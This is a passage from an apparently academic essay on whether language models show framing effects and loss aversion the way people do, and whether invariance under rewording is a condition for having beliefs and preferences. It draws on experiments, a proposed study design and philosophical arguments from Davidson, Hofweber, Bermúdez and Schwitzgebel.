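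Yechiam and Tarabeih tested imitation by giving GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both older models, research on loss aversion. The models then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets, each with a prize of $6 and a possible loss of $2 or more. To estimate a model's loss aversion, the researchers divided $6 by the largest loss it accepted and by the smallest loss it rejected, then averaged the two ratios. A score of 2 means that a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain.

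| What the model read first | Loss aversion reported in people | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o's loss aversion came close to the reported figure in both cases, even though Yechiam and Tarabeih say the research clearly presented loss aversion as a bias. Qwen's loss aversion moved in the same direction, but only slightly. GPT-4o scored 1.52 when given the whole paper with the strong result instead of just its abstract.

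GPT-4o scored 1.09 when given no research to read. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a very minor bias, but it may not be a bias. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally has no reason to accept or reject an even chance of winning or losing $6. If she rejects that bet but accepts it when the possible loss is $5, her score is 1.1.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that became more loss averse may just have been following this instruction. Another of their experiments is more convincing because it described a fictitious study without such an instruction. Qwen scored 1.74 when the people in that study were loss averse and about 0.93 when they favoured gains. GPT-4o's score moved less, from about 1.07 to 1.24. Changing the study's size from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference, although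 a careful reader would trust the smaller study less.

The models also copied behaviour that revealed nothing about people's tastes. In one experiment, they read about two fictional currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and learned that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The larger amount was enough to explain that preference, but both models still tended to favour Tenits in their own choices.

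These results all concern text in the prompt, which usually influences a model more directly than text it saw in training. They make it plausible that models learn biases from published research, but they don't establish how often this happens. By contrast, people who recognised the disease problem in the COVIDiSTRESS survey showed a smaller framing effect.

Changing the vignettes can help show whether a model is responding to the framing or recalling published results. If a model shows a large gap between the two wordings of the disease problem, but not in a new story with the same structure and different numbers, it is probably recalling the original. Researchers can also keep the familiar story but change the outcomes, so that the sure option still saves 200 people while the gamble has a 90% chance of saving all 600. A model that still chooses the sure option when the text says "saved"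 may be repeating the published answer.

If the effect persists in new vignettes, recall of one problem can't explain it, but imitation of a general pattern still could. To rule that out, researchers would need a model trained on text without any descriptions of framing effects. Even then, ordinary writing may contain the pattern because people produced it. Altered vignettes can also be harder to understand or less realistic, so people should answer them too. Researchers can then compare any change in the model's gap between frames with the change in people's.

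### Estimating preferences and errors together

A choice reflects both what the chooser prefers and how reliably it acts on that preference. Someone who takes the sure option 72% of the time may prefer it only slightly, or she may prefer it strongly but answer at random in 56% of cases, choosing the gamble in half of those. Easy questions help to distinguish these explanations. If she picks a clearly better option 98% of the time, she can't be answering at random in more than about 4% of cases, as long as she is equally careful with both kinds of question.

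Joint models do this systematically by estimating preferences and errors from the same set of choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied one to three open-weight models playing games with a scripted partner. In one game, for example, each player decides how many of ten tokens to contribute to a common project. The preference part of their model describes how much the player values its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The error part allows for noisy choices, short-sighted planning, repeating the last move and occasional random answers. In simplified form, the chance of choosing action a is:

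P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)) + ε / n

Q(a) is how good action a looks given the player's preferences, β measures how closely the player follows Q, ε is the rate of random answers and n is the number of actions. The sum runs over all available actions. In each game, the researchers ran 500 scenarios and repeated 100 of them ten times to help show how noisy the choices are.

The model was fitted on some scenarios and tested on others. It predicted choices better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions, and better than one that estimated errors but assumed that each player had exactly the preferences its instructions described. In most cases, a model fitted to one game also predicted choices in another at least as accurately as an ideal planner that knew the instructions.

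Results from standard tests of preferences, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else, carried over less well to the games. Without instructions about what to value, the language models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight in these tests, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. That looks like a failure of procedure invariance, though the games also require players to respond to a partner, so the tasks aren't strictly equivalent.

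Abels and colleagues note that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from errors. A low contribution, for example, might mean that a player doesn't care about its partner or that it fails to think ahead. They also used only one description of each game, so some of what they call a preference could depend on the wording. A framing study could add a term for the wording to the value of the sure option and estimate it alongside the scale and the rate of random answers. This would show whether the wording changes what the chooser values or only how noisy its answers are.

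### A study that would meet these requirements

A study along these lines would be feasible with current models and an ordinary online sample:

1. Write 200 new vignettes by combining different topics, amounts and probabilities at random. Each has a gain version and a loss version with complete descriptions of both options, because the size and direction of the effect in people depend on this, as DeKay found. The amount that the sure option saves varies, so that researchers can estimate what the wording is worth. The original disease problem and a few altered copies go in as a test of recall.
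2. Ask 400 people to make 24 choices each, four of them easy. A week later, they see 16 of the other vignettes again, eight unchanged and eight in the other wording. The unchanged ones provide the noise baseline. People may recognise these more readily than the reworded ones, which would make the baseline look too low, so the researchers should also ask which vignettes they remember.
3. Give each model the same texts, instructions and two answers, in separate sessions. Ten sessions for each version of the 200 vignettes come to 4,000 per model. The order and labels of the options vary at random for both people and models.
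4. Run the models at low and high reasoning settings, and give half of the people a time limit.
5. Fit one joint model to all the choices, with a separate scale, rate of random answers and wording effect for each person and each language model. The wording effect should also be allowed to vary between vignettes.

The main result would be where each model's wording effect, measured as a share of what is at risk, falls in the range found among people. A model with a framing gap of 80 points could be in the middle of that range if it values the options much as people do but chooses less randomly.

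## Whether invariance is a reasonable condition for having beliefs and preferences

A study like this would measure how much a model's answers depend on wording, and how the model compares with people in this respect. It could show that a model has no beliefs or preferences only if having them requires some degree of invariance. Several philosophers have argued that attitudes require coherence, and giving the same answer to equivalent descriptions seems to be part of coherence.

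### The argument for the condition

Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out at the same time what the speaker means and what she believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that Davidson thought this possible only if the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and that they largely fit together. Isolated "beliefs" that didn't fit with the others would not be beliefs. David Lewis also made coherence a precondition for attributing beliefs. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. Such prediction would be difficult if every rewording changed the system's behaviour.

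Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has beliefs and preferences only if they form a largely coherent pattern.
2. Coherence includes taking the same attitude to equivalent descriptions.
3. Language models' answers change between equivalent descriptions.
4. The changes are so large or so widespread that no largely coherent pattern remains.
5. Therefore, language models do not have beliefs or preferences.

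The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 4, because premise 1 requires only a *largely* coherent pattern and so allows for some changed answers. Premise 4 therefore needs evidence about how much of a model's behaviour depends on wording, not just examples of prompts where it does.

Herrmann and Levinstein develop the idea into four criteria for a belief-like representation inside a language model:

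- **Accuracy:** it mostly distinguishes true claims from false ones, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent, including when a sentence is rephrased, and it also covers combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

The second criterion requires that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict. If they don't, the researcher's finding probably reflects the wording more than the model's view of the cup and the dog.

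These criteria support premise 4 less than they seem to. All of them come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that people aren't perfectly coherent either, only coherent enough for talk of beliefs to be useful. The criteria also concern a representation inside the model. Researchers look for it with a probe, a separate program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a sentence as true. A model could represent the number of deaths in the same way under both wordings of the disease problem and still choose differently. The framing gap in its choices would then not count against its having beliefs about the outcome.

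A probe can also fail for more than one reason. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had judged common facts with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The models may have had no stable representation of truth, or the probes may have picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

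Uniformity is the least plausible of the four conditions as a condition for having beliefs. A model that represented truth one way for cities and another way for numbers would fail it, but could still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and include uniformity because it lets researchers find beliefs on new subjects without starting again each time. Nobody requires uniformity of people, who successfully attributed beliefs to each other long before anyone could look inside a brain.

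### Breaking a norm and falling outside it

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between being irrational and being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because the norm doesn't apply to it. So the same changed answer can't show both that a model is irrational and that it has no beliefs, because norms of belief don't apply to something without beliefs.

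Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are for. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't. If a model is trained only to predict text, its states are for predicting text. A false state that does this well isn't defective, so it isn't a belief. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change what these states are for and turn them into beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text that people chose for its truth might do the same.

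On this view, a model's history matters more than its consistency. But the argument about text prediction may also count against human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein, replying to a similar argument, point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, and people still track the truth because it is useful. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that tracking the truth as a means differs from having truth as a standard. They would then have to explain how human beliefs acquired that standard, since evolution also rewarded truth only as a means.

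They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Let as(p) be the probability that the model answers yes, in any form, to "Is it the case that p?", and let ds(p) be the probability that it answers no. Its credence, or strength of belief, is:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model says yes 72% of the time, no 8% of the time and something evasive otherwise, its credence is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. The definition allows a model's credences to be incoherent. For instance, a model may assent to "not p" more or less often than it dissents from p. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the model's rationality but still hold that the model has credences.

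Rewording causes a deeper problem for the definition, which assigns credences to propositions, while a researcher has to ask about sentences. Suppose the formula gives the model a credence of 0.9 when the researcher asks whether 200 of the 600 people will live, and 0.5 when the researcher asks whether 400 will die. If both sentences express the same proposition, the formula gives two values for one credence. One could assign credences to sentences instead, or average over wordings, but the definition as it stands assumes some invariance.

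The same numbers show why a believer should want invariance. Hofweber and colleagues appeal to an argument by James Joyce that uses the Brier score, which penalises each credence by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better.

| Credences in the two descriptions | Penalty if both are true | Penalty if both are false |
|---|---|---|
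| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Averaging the two credences lowers the penalty by 0.08 whatever the facts are. In general, the reduction is half the square of the difference between them, so anyone who cares about accuracy has a reason to remove the difference. But the argument assumes that the agent already has credences. It therefore supports invariance as a standard for believers, but doesn't show that an agent must meet that standard to have beliefs. It also doesn't carry over to preferences, because they have no true value to be close to. The nearest equivalent is the money that an agent can lose through inconsistent choices.

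Hofweber and colleagues think inconsistency is hard to interpret even in a model that has beliefs. Developers train models on text that contradicts itself, so inconsistent answers could mean either that a model has failed to be coherent or that it has learned its training text well. Framing effects raise the same difficulty, because people who are susceptible to framing wrote much of that text. To separate the two explanations, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial data whose consistency they controlled. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the data were.

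### The parity argument

The simplest reply to the argument against models is that it would also apply to people:

1. People give different answers to equivalent descriptions.
2. People have beliefs and preferences.
3. Therefore, giving different answers to equivalent descriptions does not rule out having beliefs and preferences.

DeKay found a framing gap of 10 points with complete descriptions, which supports the first premise, and hardly anyone would deny the second. The argument therefore refutes the strict condition, under which a single violation shows that an agent has no attitudes. It doesn't show that language models have attitudes, since many things that give inconsistent answers have none.

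It doesn't refute premise 4 either, because someone could accept that people are coherent enough while denying that models are. We also have much more evidence about people than their answers to questionnaires, because they make plans, carry them out and are surprised when things go wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein drew this contrast in 2024, when they wrote that models do no long-term planning. The contrast is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents, but it hasn't disappeared.

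Critics of the parity argument might also say that people violate invariance only when a choice is close or unfamiliar. The two disease programmes save the same number of lives on average, and few people have ever had to make such a choice. Perhaps people have firm preferences about most things, and wording affects their choices only when they have little else to go on.

This is partly true, since people who knew a lot about basketball were less sensitive to how a player's record was described. But familiarity does not reliably protect people from framing effects. Physicians showed a large effect when choosing between cancer treatments, and intelligence agents showed larger effects than students. Kühberger reports that most variations of the disease problem changed the size of the effect without removing it. Many of the models' failures are also excusable because the options were close. When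 Zhang and colleagues reworded requests for advice, the recommendation almost never switched between yes and no. The four models tested for preference reversals in 2026 were much more consistent when one gamble was clearly better.

A more promising objection is that people correct themselves. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) writes that people typically back-pedal when someone points out a classic framing effect, and cites a 1999 study in which showing both wordings together reduced the bias. A person who back-pedals treats her two answers as about the same thing, which is good evidence that she has a view about it.

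However, in most of the experiments where the same people answered both versions, the gap was smaller but did not disappear. And a patient who hears only a treatment's survival rate never gets the chance to correct herself, yet nobody doubts that she has preferences about her health. The objection does identify a possible difference between people and models, but the studies of gain-loss framing in models don't establish whether it exists.

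The remaining objection is that people may have no settled preference in the cases where framing changes their choices. If so, framing effects don't show that people's preferences violate invariance. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, argue that rationality requires invariance only if the descriptions leak no information and the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Completeness is implausibly demanding, because someone may think a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without there being an exact price at which she would be indifferent. If one description leads her to sell it for $6 and another leads her to hold out for $9, neither answer goes against her values.

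This defence has limits. She still shouldn't accept $3, and she has to be careful if she trades repeatedly. If she buys for $9 under one description and sells for $6 under the other, she loses $3, even though each trade was acceptable alone.

Accepting the objection changes the parity argument but doesn't defeat it. A person with no settled ranking of the two disease programmes lacks one preference, but she still believes that people are at risk and wants them to live. By the same reasoning, a model that changes its answer to the disease problem may lack a settled preference between those two programmes. Concluding that it has no preferences at all would take far more evidence.

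### Agamemnon's two descriptions

Preferences can also be incomplete because an agent's values conflict. Sher and McKenzie mention Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. He can rank his options as a son or as a citizen, but has no principle for combining the two rankings. Bermúdez goes further and argues that an agent can rationally hold conflicting preferences about what they know is a single act.

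His main example comes from Aeschylus. The Greek fleet is on its way to Troy when the wind drops, and Agamemnon learns that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis if the fleet is to sail on. According to Bermúdez, two things are then true:

- Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- Agamemnon prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

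Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act so, unlike Lois Lane, he wouldn't be helped by learning another fact. Bermúdez calls Agamemnon's preferences quasi-cyclical. Someone with truly circular preferences would always prefer another option to the one she chooses. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon avoids this because people prefer outcomes under a description rather than outcomes in themselves.

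Bermúdez argues that this can be rational because people have reasons for their preferences, and some reasons have force only under a particular description. A commander's duty is prominent under one description of the sacrifice, and a father's love under the other. In a complicated situation, a person who deliberates well should respond to all the reasons, and she may end up with quasi-cyclical preferences as a result. Bermúdez requires that the descriptions not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs, as Dohrn (2024) summarises in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*

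Self-control is another example. Someone tempted by another drink may prefer it to a clear head in the morning, but prefer resisting temptation to having the drink. Resisting is how she gets the clear head, so describing that option as resisting temptation lets her do what she had planned. In a 1975 experiment that Bermúdez cites, children could have a small treat at once or wait for a bigger one. They waited 13 minutes on average when told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, and 5 minutes when told to think of them as yummy and chewy. This shows that redescribing a temptation can help people resist it, but not that any child held both preferences at once, since each group thought about the treats in only one way.

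Several critics accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that his preferences conflict. Francesco Guala, whose view Dohrn reports, thinks the conflict is among a person's wishes, which she has to resolve before she has a preference. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, suggests that the preferences hold only when other things are equal. Other things being equal, Agamemnon would rather obey Artemis than fail his people, but other things aren't equal when obeying her means killing his daughter. On this reading, he can have both preferences without violating invariance.

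Dohrn adds that preferences are supposed to guide action. If someone deliberately and voluntarily does one thing rather than another, it is odd to say that she prefers the other. Macbeth kills King Duncan although he thinks it is his duty to protect him. Bermúdez treats regret like Macbeth's as a sign that a person still has the preference he didn't act on, but Dohrn replies that Macbeth may have changed his mind or still have a wish that he overrode. Bermúdez answers his critics that some reasons stop motivating a person when she steps back from the description, so she can't always combine them into one neutral preference. Dohrn points out that this would show only that those reasons can't influence a neutral preference, not that preferences depend on descriptions.

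The disagreement is partly about the word "preference". If it means the ranking a person finally acts on, the critics seem to be right. If it also covers how she values an act under a description, Bermúdez's account is reasonable. On either reading, Agamemnon has attitudes towards his daughter, his fleet and the goddess, and his situation is tragic because these attitudes conflict. Inconsistent evaluations can therefore be a sign that an agent cares about several things.

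The defence doesn't cover every framing effect. "Murder" and "obedience" point to different reasons, but Kühberger doubts that anyone could justify preferring a project described as having a 70% chance of success to one described as having a 30% chance of failure. Bermúdez separates his cases from the classic experiments, where people usually don't notice that the descriptions are equivalent. His argument therefore does little to justify a person or model changing their answer to the disease problem when the wording changes.

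### Between believing and not believing

All these arguments assume that an agent either has an attitude or lacks it. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, rejects this assumption. On his account, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match a stereotype made up of dispositions, such as the dispositions to say that there is beer in the fridge, to go there when one wants a beer, to infer that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. No single disposition is necessary, but the more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief.

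Some deviations don't count against a belief because something excuses them. For example, Joe may believe that he has beer but be too stingy to admit it to a thirsty guest. When deviations have no excuse, a person can end up between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. In some situations she is quite confident that he smokes, and in others she is quite confident that he doesn't, which is different from being 60% confident that he does. If her belief changes with the situation, it is unclear what she believes while she is at work and not thinking about him.

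In Schwitzgebel's view, once we've described all of Geraldine's dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. The same goes for desires. If someone loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others for no apparent reason, there may be no answer to whether she really likes it. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* applies the idea to people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as if they weren't.

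This account fits well with a respondent who would take the sure option when she reads about survivors and gamble when she reads about deaths. She is between preferring the sure option and preferring the gamble, and whether it is reasonable to say she prefers one of them depends on our purpose. Schwitzgebel makes this point about belief with Ellen, who says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine but correctly uses words like "anarquista" for men. It is reasonable to say Ellen believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to predict her mistakes in Spanish.

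The purpose matters in the same way for a language model. A company that always uses one prompt template can usefully say that its model prefers caution, even if other wordings would make the model bolder. The same claim would not be useful to a company whose customers describe their problems in their own words, because the model's caution could vary with their wording.

The account also suggests which failures matter most, because the deviations it excuses tend to be confined to particular circumstances, after which the usual pattern returns. A model's bias towards the label "A" is a little like this if its choices make sense once the researcher removes the labels. An effect that appears across many topics and phrasings is harder to excuse. Schwitzgebel says that if someone's dispositions varied widely with no recognisable pattern, we would have to call it insanity. Framing effects in people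 and models are far from that, because their direction is usually predictable.

However, even a perfectly invariant model might be only an in-between case. Schwitzgebel treats conscious experiences such as surprise as central to the stereotype, and intends the account for human beings. If a model has no experiences, it matches only the parts of the stereotype that concern behaviour and reasoning, however consistent it is.

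Representationalists will object that all this describes only the symptoms of belief. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) contrasts Schwitzgebel's "superficial" account with "deep" ones, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern. On a deep account, Geraldine might have a stored belief that fear keeps her from admitting. Someone who accepts a deep account has to look inside a model for evidence of what it believes, as Herrmann and Levinstein recommend, while someone who accepts Schwitzgebel's has to test the model's behaviour in many more situations.

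### Weaker conditions

If strict invariance is too demanding, a weaker version might still separate agents that have attitudes from those that don't. The table applies four versions to earlier results.

| Condition | What counts as failure | A result from people | A result from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised equivalence | Answering differently although the agent accepts that the descriptions match | At least 55% of Frisch's students failed on the disease problem | Unclear: Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models whether the prompts matched |
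| After reflection | Answering differently even after thinking both versions through | 73% chose the worse pair of money decisions, but people always chose the better one once they saw the totals: a pass | More reasoning cut the minimum disagreement between choices and prices only from 34% to 27%: a possible failure |
| By degree | A change larger than some agreed limit | A typical gap of about 25 points | A gap of 62 points for GPT-4.1 without information cards |
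| Within a domain | A substantial change on the topic in question | Basketball experts nearly passed on players but failed on medical treatments | With cards, GPT-4.1 nearly passed on three scenarios but failed on the outbreak |

Requiring an agent to respond in the same way to descriptions it recognises as equivalent is the fairest of these conditions as a test of rationality. It exempts Pierre and anyone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. But failing it can't show that an agent has no beliefs, because recognising that two descriptions are equivalent already involves a belief about them. Nor can it easily show that an agent has no preferences, since Frisch's students failed the test and presumably still wanted people to survive.

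Zhang and colleagues came close to applying this condition when they told models to ignore the phrasing, which reduced the effect of the wording but didn't remove it. A model would fail the condition most clearly if it correctly wrote out the chances of both success and failure and its recommendation still changed with the wording.

Requiring invariance only after reflection covers more cases, including people who would see the match but haven't yet thought about it. But reflection can create a preference the agent did not have before, as well as reveal an existing one. The result for models is also hard to classify, because no model was shown its choice and its prices together, and a model that was might revise them.

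Davidson's and Herrmann and Levinstein's arguments support a condition that comes in degrees, which is the version premise 4 needs. To apply it, someone has to choose a measure and a limit. With a limit of 30 points, the typical human result and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a gap of 27 points, would pass, and GPT-4.1 would fail. But GPT-4.1's gap may be larger partly because its answers are less random. If the limit on the gap were the only requirement, a model that chose at random would also pass, because it would have no gap. So a reasonable version would also require the agent to respond to changes that matter, such as by choosing the sure option more often when it saves more people.

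Requiring invariance only within a domain lets us attribute beliefs and preferences one topic at a time. This fits the human evidence, since the same people can have firm views about basketball players and unsettled ones about treatments. Researchers should choose the domain before they see the results, because otherwise they could shrink it until the agent passes. By this condition, GPT-4.1 with information cards could have a settled preference about reserve funds, storm damage and wildfires but not about outbreaks. That description, though it sounds strange, is the same kind that seems right for the basketball experts.
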